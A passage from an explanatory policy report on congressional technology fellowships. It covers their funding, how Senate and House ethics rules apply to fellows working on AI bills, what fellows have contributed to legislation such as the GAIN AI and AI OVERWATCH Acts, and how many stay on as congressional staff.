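The second and third funders in the table mainly manage donor-advised funds. A donor puts money into such a fund, takes the tax deduction and recommends grants, which the managing organization makes in its own name. The filings therefore show which organizations passed on nearly half of Horizon's recorded money, but not who supplied it. The donors could be dozens of unconnected people or a few with large investments in AI. This money is a much better example of hidden funding than the Open Philanthropy grants that started the dispute.

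Horizon named some smaller supporters in 2023, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. In 2025 it told the Washington Examiner that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum. Because filings appear late, Grantable's figures may omit recent grants, and Horizon's current mix of funders could be broader or narrower than they show. Although a sponsor can have good reasons to protect a donor's privacy, Horizon's rule against accepting donors with a policy agenda depends on its own judgment of their motives while their names stay private.

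### Three fellows under the ethics rules

Under House and Senate rules, whether a fellow may work on an AI bill depends on the kind of funding the fellow receives. The table shows how the rules apply to each kind, using both versions of the Senate's guidance on funders.

| Who funds the fellowship | Senate, if only a main funder counts | Senate, if every funder counts | House |
|---|---|---|---|
| One main foundation, through a sponsor | The fellow must avoid the foundation's interests | The same | The rule covers the sponsor, and the foundation only if it gains an "undue advantage" |
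| A pool that is 35% AI companies | The fellow can probably work on the bill | The fellow must stay off most AI bills | The companies are not the sponsor, but the "undue advantage" condition could apply |
| Several foundations with no stake in AI | The fellow can work on the bill | The fellow can work on it unless policy aims count as interests | The fellow can work on it unless it benefits the sponsor |

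The first case depends heavily on the meaning of "interest". Suppose a fellow whose sponsor got most of its money from Open Philanthropy had worked on Blumenthal's licensing plan in 2023. If only financial interests count, the fellow could have worked on it, because a grantmaker does not need a license and has no AI products to sell. If policy aims also count, the fellow would have had to stay off the plan once Open Philanthropy campaigned for or against it.

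An office would also have had to decide how far back to trace the money. The main-funder version of the Senate's rule covers an "individual" as well as a company or industry. If the office treated Moskovitz as the real source, his shares in Anthropic would give him a financial interest in the plan, since Anthropic would need a license. The fellow could then no longer rely on the narrow meaning of "interest".

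Open Philanthropy both sponsored and funded the 2022 class, so even the House's rule, which focuses on sponsors, would have covered the organization if any of those fellows had gone to the House. Horizon's independence put Open Philanthropy one step further from the fellows, so the House rule applied to it less strongly. The Senate's rule focuses on the source of funding and should have applied as before.

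It is less clear that Horizon still belongs in this first case. Good Ventures was by far its largest named donor from 2022 to 2024, but gave less than half of the recorded total. Whether it was the "primary" source depends on how an office interprets that word and on who gave through the donor-advised funds.

Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia all stood to gain or lose money from AI regulation, so the meaning of "interest" hardly matters for the AAAS fellows. The main question is whether the companies' 35% share of the funding is enough for the Senate's rule to apply. The rule's wording groups companies by industry, so AAAS could not avoid it by splitting the cost among five companies. But 35% is not most of the money, and a host office that counted only main funders could reasonably let the fellows work on AI.

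The stricter version would have barred the fellows from most of the work AAAS had recruited them to do. AAAS could not have solved this by paying for salaries with foundation money and for training with the companies' money, because the Senate ethics committee counts support for a fellowship's expenses as well as pay. The offices may also have received confidential permission from the committee.

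A fellowship "presented by" one company raises a more obvious problem. Under either version, a Senate fellow should not work on issues related to Google's interests if Google pays most of the fellow's cost. But the label does not show how much Google pays, so an office would still need to ask.

The third case resembles TechCongress, which relies on foundations and says that none is dominant. A fellow there can work on AI under nearly any reading. The exception would be a bill that one of the foundations was actively campaigning on, if the Senate counts every funder and treats policy aims as interests. A foundation's endowment may also include shares in technology companies, but there is good reason to doubt that the Senate means to count ordinary investments as interests, because almost no foundation could then pay for a technology fellow.

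On this analysis, the AAAS cohort raised a harder question than Horizon if the rules cover only financial interests, but Horizon raised the harder one if they also cover policy aims. POGO says the restriction is meant to keep fellowships from becoming a back door for lobbying. Foundations, like companies, can pay for campaigns on legislation, which is another reason to count policy aims.

### The dispute since 2023

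Senator Ted Cruz of Texas took up the issue in the summer of 2024, but he asked about the executive branch. He wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce and Transportation departments and the National Science Foundation, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. He asked whether they had used staff on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The White House had announced that agencies had finished all the actions due by April but had hired only 150 people for AI jobs, and Cruz wanted to know who had done the rest of the work.

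In his letter to the National Science Foundation, dated 1 July and published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz cites Politico's October report as his source for critics' concerns about AI fellows. That report had covered fellows in Congress at length and listed the Commerce Committee, where Cruz was the senior Republican, among their workplaces. Cruz asks for each borrowed worker's title, office, duties and written agreement, but asks nothing about fellows in the Senate.

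Cruz concluded that large AI companies were in effect influencing policy from the inside, though the two funders he named, Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, were wealthy individuals using their own money. He had better grounds for his complaint about transparency. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) noted a 2022 GAO finding that the government did not know how often agencies used the program. The Senate at least requires forms for its own fellows, though they are patchy.

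In September 2024 Cruz also wrote to the RAND Corporation, a research organization that has hosted Horizon fellows. Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) reports that he asked about RAND's part in drafting the executive order and for a list of staff who had worked with the government. Axios had suggested that a Republican victory that November could turn his inquiry into a long investigation. Republicans won the Senate and Cruz became the committee's chair, but his office did not reply when the Washington Examiner contacted it in 2026 for a report on AI staff in the Biden White House.

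The Washington Examiner's 2025 report shifted the argument to China. Moskovitz has identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many effective altruists support limits on selling advanced chips to China. The newspaper found that the Horizon profiles of two fellows, one with the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department, mentioned work on export controls. It also pointed out that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow before he introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill on chip sales. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. National security conservatives support export controls for their own reasons, so an office's position on chips is weak evidence of a fellow's influence.

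The 2026 report concerned Ben Buchanan, who had joined the Biden White House from CSET. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, and Buchanan later helped design export controls that Anthropic supported. According to the documents, Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, which weakens the comparison with Horizon's fellows. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

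Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Reports about the early Horizon fellows generally use the old name, so anyone tracing a fellowship's funding across several years has to search for both.

By September 2026 senior officials were attacking effective altruism itself. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's research chief, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". The administration opposes most new AI regulation and thinks the movement spreads exaggerated fears. The public does not seem to agree that the fears are exaggerated, since a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans believe AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying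 humanity.

The administration fears that talk of catastrophe will lead to unnecessary rules, whereas Raji and Venkatasubramanian feared in 2023 that it would spare companies from necessary ones. The officials were mainly arguing about military AI and new rules, not about fellowships, but their attacks could make Republican offices more reluctant to accept a fellow whose sponsor has links to the movement.

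Both programs continued after the dispute. AAAS chose a second rapid-response cohort, and UC Santa Cruz announced that Dan Turner-Evans, one of its neuroscientists, would join it and advise lawmakers on AI during the 2024–25 academic year. Horizon was still recruiting in the summer of 2026, and its notice for fellowships starting in 2027 listed Congress as an option.

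## What fellows have done on AI bills

Fellows cannot introduce or vote on bills, so anything they contribute to an AI bill appears under a member's name. Outsiders learn about these contributions mainly from fellows who have described their year, sponsors that advertise their fellows' achievements, and the few offices that have answered a reporter's questions.

### Memos, hearings and meetings

Much of a fellow's work is preparing the member. Joel Burke, who became a TechCongress fellow in 2022, writes in *Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow* that an aide may spend a day on one upcoming hearing. The aide writes a memo, looks into the witnesses' backgrounds, suggests questions and explains how the hearing fits into the office's legislative plans. TechCongress teaches fellows to write memos that summarize an issue and recommend what the member should do.

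Shorr's (2018) evaluation for TechCongress, *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, gives a rough idea of how common each task is. He interviewed ten fellows from the program's first three classes and seven of the aides who supervised them. Seven fellows had used letters from members to agencies or companies, six had worked on hearings and five had taken part in meetings at the office. Only two had worked on bills and one on amendments. Shorr interviewed five of the ten in the third month of their fellowships, so some of them may have worked on bills later.

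Supervisors found fellows especially useful in meetings with companies and advocates, because a fellow could tell when a visitor's technical claims were wrong. This somewhat supports Travis Moore's argument that technical staff help an office resist lobbyists.

Letters need no vote, so they suit an office whose party is in the minority. Crystal Grant, the geneticist on Senator Elizabeth Warren's oversight staff, examined the statistical methods of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She says her work led the agency to correct its estimate of the risk that people of color would die of COVID-19. She also worked on the harm that tenant-screening algorithms could do to renters. One fellow in Shorr's evaluation thought letters could shame recipients into acting, while another thought an office that really cared about a problem should legislate.

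Fellows also negotiate with other offices. Grant looked for members likely to support a letter or bill, since more names would bring it more attention. One fellow told Shorr about calling offices promoting technology proposals the fellow considered misguided, and sometimes persuading them to change course or give up. This may influence legislation, but it would not appear in the record of any bill.

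### Where a fellow can change a bill

A fellow can change a bill most easily before a member introduces it. Suppose a senator wants AI companies to report serious security breaches, and the draft covers any company that trains a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. A fellow might notice that the draft misses companies that adapt someone else's model. The fellow then has to convince a senior aide, and perhaps the senator, and work out the wording with the Senate's legislative drafters. Once the bill is public, many more people have to agree to the same correction.

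| Stage | What a fellow can do | Who must approve the change |
|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | Suggest definitions, thresholds and exceptions | The member introducing the bill, and any cosponsors the office wants to keep |
| Committee markup, when a committee amends the bill | Draft an amendment or a complete replacement text | A member who offers it, then a majority of the committee members voting |
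| House floor | Draft an amendment and find supporters | Usually the Rules Committee, which decides what members may offer, then the House |
| Senate floor | Draft an amendment, even one on another subject | The senators managing the bill or the Senate as a whole |
| House–Senate negotiations | Send comments and compromise wording to the negotiators | The negotiators, then both chambers and usually the president |
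| After the bill becomes law | Draft letters and hearing questions about how an agency carries it out | The agency, within the limits of the law |

TechCongress' *What is the process of amending a bill?* explains that amendments range from changing a few words to replacing the entire bill. The Senate is relatively tolerant of amendments that have little to do with the bill. Many AI proposals therefore end up in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The fellow in Shorr's evaluation who worked on amendments likewise chose them to attach ideas to bills that already had a decent chance of passing.

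A committee fellow has an advantage at markup because the chair's staff prepare the text that members will amend. But the House Select Committee on China, which has hosted several technology fellows, cannot amend a bill or send one to the floor. It can publish reports and try to persuade the committees that have that authority.

### Work that fellows or their offices have confirmed

The clearest case involves a fellow from the American Physical Society (APS), the professional body for physicists. According to APS News (2026), he helped write amendments for the National Defense Authorization Act, including one on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons systems. That amendment led the Defense Department to report to Congress on the subject. Another called for a study on reusing plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. The society has an interest in presenting its fellowship well,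 but its account includes the fellow's own comments and connects him to a specific amendment and result. Both amendments called for information rather than restrictions, which probably made them easier to pass.

Burke also reports that amendments he drafted went into the NDAA and became law, though he does not identify them. His experience at an AI start-up helped him advise Senator Mike Rounds's office on its approach to AI legislation, and he worked on the Senate's AI Insight Forums. However, TechCongress lists him as a 2022 fellow with Representative August Pfluger, so he had probably finished his fellowship when the forums began in September 2023. He does not say what position he held with Rounds. His account is good evidence that a former fellow can affect AI legislation, but weaker evidence of what people do during the fellowship.

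A Senate Commerce Committee aide told Bordelon in 2023 that the committee had an AI fellow from Horizon who worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act. The act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, funds semiconductor manufacturing and scientific research, including some on AI. The aide's statement is unusually direct, but "policy related to" an act could mean writing part of it or checking how agencies carried it out. Horizon's first fellows started in 2022, so much of this work may have come after the text was final.

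Other offices confirmed less work on AI bills. A spokesperson for the House Science Committee said its Horizon fellow worked under policy staff on the committee's AI priorities, such as innovation and transparency, but named no bill. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had only limited involvement in AI and was concentrating on Young's role on a biotechnology commission. Young was one of the senators leading on AI, so a list of host offices alone would have suggested that the fellow had a larger role.

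Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held the Insight Forums so that senators could hear from technology executives, researchers and advocates. The first forum was closed to the press and public, but photographs from inside show at least two Horizon fellows, from Rounds's and Heinrich's offices. Heinrich's office said that senior staff always supervised its fellow, and Rounds's office did not respond. The photographs do not show whether the fellows did anything more than take notes, such as supplying senators with questions.

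### Work that sponsors report

TechCongress says its fellows supported the AI Research, Innovation and Accountability Act of 2023, which Senator John Thune introduced with Senator Amy Klobuchar. The bill would have required companies to assess the effects of their AI systems and to certify for themselves that the riskier ones were safe. It did not become law. TechCongress also says its fellows contributed to the National Secure Data Service Act, which is indirectly related to AI. That act became part of the CHIPS and Science Act and set up a way for federal agencies to share data while protecting privacy.

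Two former fellows presented their legislative work to the 2026 class as case studies. B Cavello, who worked for Senator Ron Wyden in 2021, discussed algorithmic accountability, and Lacey Strahm, who worked for the House Energy and Commerce Committee in 2022, discussed national data privacy. TechCongress names the fellows and their offices, which makes these examples somewhat stronger than an anonymous claim, but its summary does not mention which provisions either fellow wrote or changed.

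TechCongress' *our impact* credits the organization's fellows with "driving enactment" of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, but only with "helping organize" a 2023 Senate hearing with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The second claim is easier to believe, since aides organize most hearings. "Driving enactment" would mean that the law passed partly because of a fellow, and TechCongress gives no evidence of that.

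Horizon's profile of its House Foreign Affairs Committee fellow is similarly vague. The passage that the Washington Examiner quotes credits her with work "supporting export controls", which could mean arguing for new controls, analyzing existing ones or helping the aides who handled them. A 2023 conference biography from GLOBSEC, a security think tank, describes a technology policy fellow at the same committee whose subjects included export controls and China. It does not name her sponsor, so it is unclear whether she is the same person. Neither source mentions a bill.

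TechCongress reports that its 2025 class of 14 fellows supported legislation on generative AI, age verification and cybersecurity, but again does not name the bills. According to its list of placements, Lauren Luo worked on AI and privacy for Klobuchar, Matt Burtell on AI and competition policy for Senator Cynthia Lummis, and Akash Wasil on AI, semiconductors and export controls for the Select Committee on China. Rahul Hebbar, a computer scientist, worked on export controls for the Foreign Affairs Committee, which then hired him to continue.

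### The licensing framework and the GAIN AI Act

In two of the cases critics cite most often, the office hosting the fellow would not describe the fellow's role. One is the 2023 licensing framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the senator's Horizon fellow was helping with the plan, and said only that Blumenthal makes his own decisions and puts consumers ahead of industry.

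Congress had heard about licensing from several other people by then. Altman had publicly urged it. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, had recommended it to the House Science Committee. His colleague Jeff Alstott had written a detailed licensing proposal and said in April 2023 that he had shared it with about 40 congressional aides from both parties. Even if Blumenthal's fellow drafted part of the framework, the senators could easily have gotten the idea elsewhere.

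TechCongress's claim about the Altman hearing is also weak evidence of fellows' work on AI bills. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee that held the hearing, and TechCongress lists him as a past host. But that may be only because he hosted a fellow in 2018, as Shorr's list of interviewees shows he did.

The other case is the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in August 2025. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other rivals. Banks's office has not said whether its Horizon fellow helped with the bill. While the fellow was there, his office and Warren's jointly drafted letters raising concerns about Nvidia's dealings with China, according to the Washington Examiner.

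The letters make it more plausible that the fellow worked on related questions, but they also suggest that Banks was interested in the subject before his office wrote the bill. No published account shows who drafted the letters or the bill.

What happened next depended on many people outside Banks's office:

- On 10 September 2025 the House passed its version of the NDAA by 231 votes to 196 without the GAIN AI Act, according to Akin Gump's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). The AI amendments it did include were milder. One would have made the Defense Department report each year on its use of AI in business operations.
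- In the Senate, Roger Wicker, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, put the GAIN text into a package of changes to the defense bill. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, urged Republican senators to remove it, as Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports. The administration feared that it would interfere with selling American chips around the world.
- The Senate passed the measure, but the House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final defense bill in December. MeriTalk reported that they kept a separate provision restricting investment in Chinese technology.

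Senator Jim Banks then pursued a different version, the AI OVERWATCH Act. His office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) says that the administration put the core ideas of GAIN into a January 2026 rule on exports of Nvidia's H200 chip. The new bill would write that rule into law and ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and other countries of concern for 18 months. It would also keep part of GAIN's original idea by requiring the Commerce Department to certify, before approving exports of less advanced chips, that the sales would not reduce the American supply.

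The new bill has done better. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 21 January 2026 (House Select Committee on China, *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology*, 2026), and by July it was in the Senate's defense bill. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for adding a group of chip bills to the final package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Scott's approval was the last one needed for three of them, including AI OVERWATCH, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Both chambers still have to pass the package.

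A fellow may have helped start this process but could not have carried it through alone, and events outside Congress also mattered. In November, news reports alleged that Nvidia's chief executive had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Lawmakers and advocates quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) thought the allegations made chip legislation more likely.

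### The main AI bills of 2026

Published accounts do not link any fellow to Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's Great American AI Act or to Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. Transformer describes the first bill and Irwin describes the second, but neither mentions a fellow. TechCongress's list of 2026 placements shows which of its fellows worked closest to these and other bills.

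| Bill | Nearest TechCongress fellow in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Matthew McMillan, in Trahan's office | His listed work is consumer protection, especially privacy |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | None in Moran's office | Any sign of a fellow's involvement |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, in the House | Alexander Koch, with the Foreign Affairs Committee | He had not yet been placed when the committee approved the bill |
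| AI OVERWATCH Act, in the Senate | None in Banks's office | An answer from Banks's office about its earlier Horizon fellow |
| MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment | Koch, and Hope Mango with the Select Committee on China | Both cover semiconductors, but TechCongress names no bill |

Fellows from other sponsors may have worked on these bills. AAAS, for example, selected six AI fellows for Congress from more than 230 candidates for the year ending in August 2026. One was Guenevere Chen, an engineering professor who expected to work on AI and health (Wood, 2025), but the announcement came too early to describe what she did. TechCongress fellows could also have helped with bills outside their listed subjects. McMillan may well have commented on the privacy parts of an AI bill from his own office, but there is no evidence that he did.

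Moran introduced his two main AI measures, the incident reporting bill and the Kill Switch Act he cosponsored in July, before he advertised for an AI specialist in October. The position is titled "AI fellow", but Moran's office is recruiting for its own staff for the Congress that begins in January. His office therefore took a leading part in AI legislation without a dedicated AI expert, though committee staff or outside groups may have helped.

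### Why influence is hard to measure

Moran's case also shows that a simple count of bills could easily mislead. He wanted a specialist because he was already active on AI, and advocates expect him to introduce and cosponsor more AI bills next year. If he does, someone comparing 2026 with 2027 might credit the new specialist for an increase that would have happened anyway.

The same is true of offices that take fellows from outside sponsors. Shorr found that seven of the ten decisions to host a fellow came from the member's or office's committee responsibilities. An office that handles technology bills is more likely both to want a technologist and to produce such bills.

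TechCongress generally doesn't allow offices to host consecutive fellows, but Rounds's office, the Foreign Affairs Committee's majority staff, the Select Committee on China and the Judiciary Committee's Democrats hosted fellows in both 2025 and 2026. These offices are among the most involved in AI and export policy, so their legislative records would probably look impressive even without fellows.

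Confidentiality also makes fellows' contributions hard to trace. The public can see a bill's text, sponsors and votes, but not the drafts and internal memos that would show who suggested a change. Aides are supposed to let the member take the credit. One fellow told Shorr that success in a dysfunctional office meant "doing something cool that the boss gets credit for", and that colleagues competed for the chance. Fellows who later describe their work have an incentive to claim credit, since they may want to impress employers.

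Julie Lin, a hardware engineer who became a TechCongress fellow in 2022, said in an interview with TechCongress that a bill could suddenly gain momentum for reasons that even the people working on it did not understand. She was used to measuring results at Microsoft and disliked how rarely people in policy did the same. She and another person from TechCongress began building a tool to map the companies, personal histories and other influences behind legislation.

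Finally, the member decides what goes into a bill. If a senator accepts a fellow's definition of a frontier model, both have influenced the bill, since the senator could have rejected it. A fellow can also have a large effect by talking a member out of a bad idea, which then never appears in a bill. Counting bills would miss this and would reward offices for introducing measures that had no chance of passing.

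### A comparison that would help

The best available comparison would be between offices that got a fellow and offices that wanted one but did not get one. TechCongress and Horizon could identify both groups by recording every offer, since they introduce fellows to offices. If a fellow with two offers chose one Senate office over another, a researcher could follow both offices for a year. Both wanted the same fellow, so they would probably be more alike than a typical host office and a typical office that never applied.

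Fellows choose where to go, and an ambitious fellow might pick the senator most likely to pass an AI bill, which would make fellowships look more effective than they are. A researcher could reduce this problem by comparing offices that had fellows with similar offices that didn't, matched on party, committee seats and earlier AI bills. Better still, a sponsor could ask fellows who liked two offers equally to let a coin toss decide, though some offices would probably object.

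The study would also need a better measure than the number of bills introduced. Researchers could count amendments that became law, or ask engineers whether the definitions in each office's bills made technical sense. Hearings would give quicker results, because many members question the same witness on the same day. A fellow who prepared a member for Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony told Shorr that their office's questions were far better than most. Outside experts could test such claims by scoring transcripts with the questioners' names removed.

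The main practical obstacle is small sample size. In a group as small as TechCongress's 2026 class, a single office with 15 successful amendments would raise the average by one, so researchers would need to combine data from several years and several fellowship sponsors. They would also have to account for offices that lost a TechCongress fellow but found one from Horizon or AAAS instead.

Shorr's evaluation offers some evidence of fellows' effect on their offices, since he interviewed supervisors as well as fellows and asked what the fellows had done. One supervisor said that their fellow "just made us so much faster". But Shorr did not interview offices that had failed to get a fellow. He also took the program's overall success as evident and set out to learn what makes a fellow effective, leaving some questions about TechCongress's operations to a separate confidential report. His findings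 are therefore more useful for understanding the job than for estimating its effect on legislation.

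## Whether fellowships build lasting expertise in Congress

After a year in a Senate office, a fellow can stay in Congress, take a job elsewhere in government or join a think tank. Sponsors may count all three as retention, but only the first leaves Congress with an expert on its own staff. Suppose one of three fellows joins a senator's staff, another the State Department and the third a think tank. Their sponsor could truthfully report a retention rate of 100% for policy work, 67% for government or 33% for Congress.

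### What the programs count

The table sorts the published figures by where the fellows went.

| Where former fellows stayed | Program and date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | TechCongress, 2023 | "Just under a third" |
| Congress | TechCongress, December 2025 | 27% (35 of 130) |
| Congress | TechCongress, 2026 | 21% (31 of more than 146) |
| Government | TechCongress, undated | More than two-thirds |
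| Policy or government | Horizon, July 2026 | More than 90% |
| Policy, public service or graduate school | Horizon, 2025 | 100% |
| Policy | AAAS, older figure for all its fellows | 40–50% |
| Science policy | AAAS, older figure for fellows in Congress | About a third |

The 2023 figure comes from Travis Moore, TechCongress's founder, who told Bordelon that two-thirds of its fellows would like to stay in Congress but just under a third could. Moore blamed a "resource crunch". Some offices may also have had the money but preferred to spend it on someone else.

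TechCongress's later counts are lower and inconsistent. In June 2025 it reported that 30 of its 123 fellows had become full-time congressional staff. Six months later, *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) added five people from that year's class, for a total of 35 out of 130 fellows. TechCongress's 2026 job advertisement for a *Vice President of Expansion* gives 31. The number of people ever hired cannot fall, so either one of the last two figures is wrong or they measure different things. The advertisement may also include 2026 fellows who had not yet finished, which would lower the percentage. A reasonable estimate is that about a quarter of fellows became full-time congressional staff.

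The 2025 class did better, with five of its 14 fellows moving into staff jobs. All five work on technology, but most also cover other subjects. Dhruv Kathuria, for example, became a legislative assistant to Representative Jan Schakowsky, covering labor, trade, manufacturing and consumer protection as well as emerging technologies. A technologist who joins a personal office permanently may therefore have less time for technology than a fellow does.

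These counts cover people Congress has hired, whether or not they still work there. Schakowsky and Senator Cynthia Lummis, who hired another of the five, announced in 2025 that they would not run again, so two of the five jobs will end in January 2027 unless the aides have already moved.

In an undated description of the program, TechCongress says that over two-thirds of fellows stay in the "public sector", which includes federal agencies. This differs from Moore's two-thirds, which was the share of fellows who wanted to stay in Congress, whether or not they succeeded.

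Horizon's figures are the highest and the broadest. When Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows, Founders Pledge, which recommends charities to donors, reported that everyone who had finished had stayed in policy and public service. It added that it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. The listing for the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* repeated the 100% figure but included alumni who had gone to graduate programs, such as the one at RAND. By early 2026, Horizon had changed this to "a large majority" in its job advertisement. The July call that Binghamton University published says over 90% moved into full-time roles in policy and government.

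Horizon's retention rate of more than 90% is impressive for a program that does not require policy experience, but it does not measure how many fellows stay in Congress. Many Horizon fellows start at think tanks and count as retained if they stay there. Only two of the 15 fellows in the first class went to Congress, and both would have counted as retained even if they had left Congress for other policy jobs when their fellowships ended.

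AAAS's published percentages are lower, perhaps because many of its fellows are academics who intend to return to academia. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, quotes an AAAS estimate that 40–50% of fellows continue in policy the following year, "not necessarily in federal government". Another 20–25% return to their previous sector, and 20–25% use the year to move into something new. Most of these fellows worked in agencies. An old Physics Today article, *Scientists Put Their Minds to Policy and Diplomacy*, gives AAAS's estimate that fellows in Congress split about equally between their old careers, new directions and science policy.

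The AAAS alumni site separately reports that 76% of alumni continued to advocate for specific policies, 84% translate scientific content to address complex problems, and 88% gained lasting professional connections. The site gives no response rate, so it is unclear whether these figures describe most of the program's roughly 4,000 alumni or only the enthusiastic ones who answered. The figures also don't measure retention, since a former fellow who is now a chemistry professor and writes to her senator once a year could count as an advocate. AAAS has reported in more detail on its fellows at the US Agency for International Development between 2018 and 2022, but that was an executive agency, not part of Congress.

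### Whether the fellowship makes the difference

People who apply for a policy fellowship already want to work in policy, and some would have done so without one. The best available study on this point is *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* by The People Lab, a research group at Harvard. It compares fellows with finalists for the same programs who did not take part.

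The researchers followed more than 2,000 applicants to four American programs, using professional profiles that covered careers from well before the fellowships to as long as nine years after them. They measured the change in the share of fellows in government jobs and subtracted the same change among finalists. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as a lasting preference for public service.

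Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than comparable finalists to have a government job in the year after the fellowship. The gap shrank later but was still significant eight years after the fellowships began. Finalists were more likely to be in universities, consulting, law or other private work.

This is good evidence that a fellowship can change a career, but none of the four programs placed people mainly in Congress. They were Foster America, Govern for America, the Public Rights Project and the Presidential Management Fellows Program, which recruited for federal agencies until President Trump ended it in February 2025. A House office can have at most 18 permanent staff, so it usually has a harder time finding a vacancy for someone it likes than an agency with thousands of employees does. The effect on government employment might be similar for TechCongress fellows, but the effect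 on employment in Congress is probably smaller.

TechCongress and Horizon could repeat the study with their own applicants. TechCongress typically interviews 35 to 40 people and accepts about 15, which leaves 20 or more unsuccessful interviewees a year. Interviewees from several years would make a usable comparison group, and most could be traced through public career profiles. The researchers should record jobs in Congress separately from other government jobs, because a combined figure would not show how many people work in Congress.

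### How many experts this adds up to

Even a good retention rate produces few experts if the program is small. TechCongress placed 15 fellows in 2026. Suppose a program of that size runs every year, a third of its fellows join congressional staff, and each stays for three more years. Five would join each year, so the number of former fellows on staff would level off at about 15.

Congress has 535 members, each with a personal office, so this is one former fellow for every 36 offices, even before counting committees. The next table shows the results under different assumptions.

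| Fellows a year | Share who join the staff | Further years they stay | Former fellows on staff | Members' offices per former fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | One-third | 1 | 5 | 107 |
| 15 | One-quarter | 3 | 11 | 48 |
| 15 | One-third | 3 | 15 | 36 |
| 15 | One-third | 6 | 30 | 18 |
| 15 | Two-thirds | 3 | 30 | 18 |
| 60 | One-third | 3 | 60 | 9 |

The one-quarter row is closest to TechCongress's own record. The two-thirds row shows what would happen if everyone who wanted to stay could, based on Moore's estimate. The last row is a guess at the combined scale of several programs, since AAAS and the scientific societies also send fellows to Congress.

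The three-year stay is an assumption, and it matters as much as the other two numbers. TechCongress does not publish how long its former fellows remain in Congress, but its records set an upper limit. If 35 fellows have been hired and all of them still work there, that is one for every 15 members' offices. The number still there is lower if any have left, which is nearly certain after ten years.

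Fifteen people could still matter if they work in the right offices and committees. A technical adviser on the Senate Commerce Committee may influence several AI bills, but may not influence any if they work for a member with no interest in technology. The example also leaves out the 15 current fellows, who roughly double the number of technologists for most of the year. But most offices would never have a current or former fellow, so a program of this size cannot give Congress general technical competence.

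### Kosar's objection

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks short terms are the central weakness of fellowships. He told Bordelon in 2023 that fellows come in and "then they’re rotating off", usually within a year or two. That makes it almost impossible for lawmakers to build the institutional expertise they need on AI.

A 12-month fellowship can end before Congress finishes work on a bill. The successor to the GAIN AI Act had still not received a final vote in December 2026, 16 months after Senator Jim Banks introduced the original bill. A fellow who arrived at the start would have left before the last negotiations. The next aide would have had the old drafts but might not have known which company objected to a definition, or which senator had privately agreed to accept it.

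Shorr's interviews for TechCongress, in *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, partly support Kosar. When he asked about longer terms, interviewees described fellows "hitting stride" after a year, just as most of them leave. He also found that fellows could take on serious work within a month or two, so a year is long enough for them to be useful to an office.

Kosar's other concern is dependence. "You get what you pay for," he told Bordelon, and a Congress that will not pay must take what others offer. One could go further and argue that free fellows weaken the case for paying for staff. A senator who gets a capable technologist for free every January has less reason to hire one or to fight for a larger staff budget. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden said that more money for staff "would reduce the need for fellowships", which suggests that fellowships presumably also reduce the need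 for that money.

In a small example from Shorr's evaluation, a fellow's closest colleague left the office two months into the fellowship, and the office had the fellow do the colleague's job until it hired a replacement. The fellow's work therefore delayed a paid hire but did not replace one. An office short of money could easily let such an arrangement continue, although ethics rules do not allow fellows simply to stand in for employees.

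Fellowships are unlikely to have caused the original decline in Congress's in-house expertise. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment and cut House committee staff in 1995, about 20 years before TechCongress existed. AAAS was already placing fellows by then, but only a few, and nobody has shown that members cited them as a reason for the cuts. Fellowships may have slowed the recovery since then, but ending them would not by itself persuade Congress to spend more on expertise.

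### The case for fellowships

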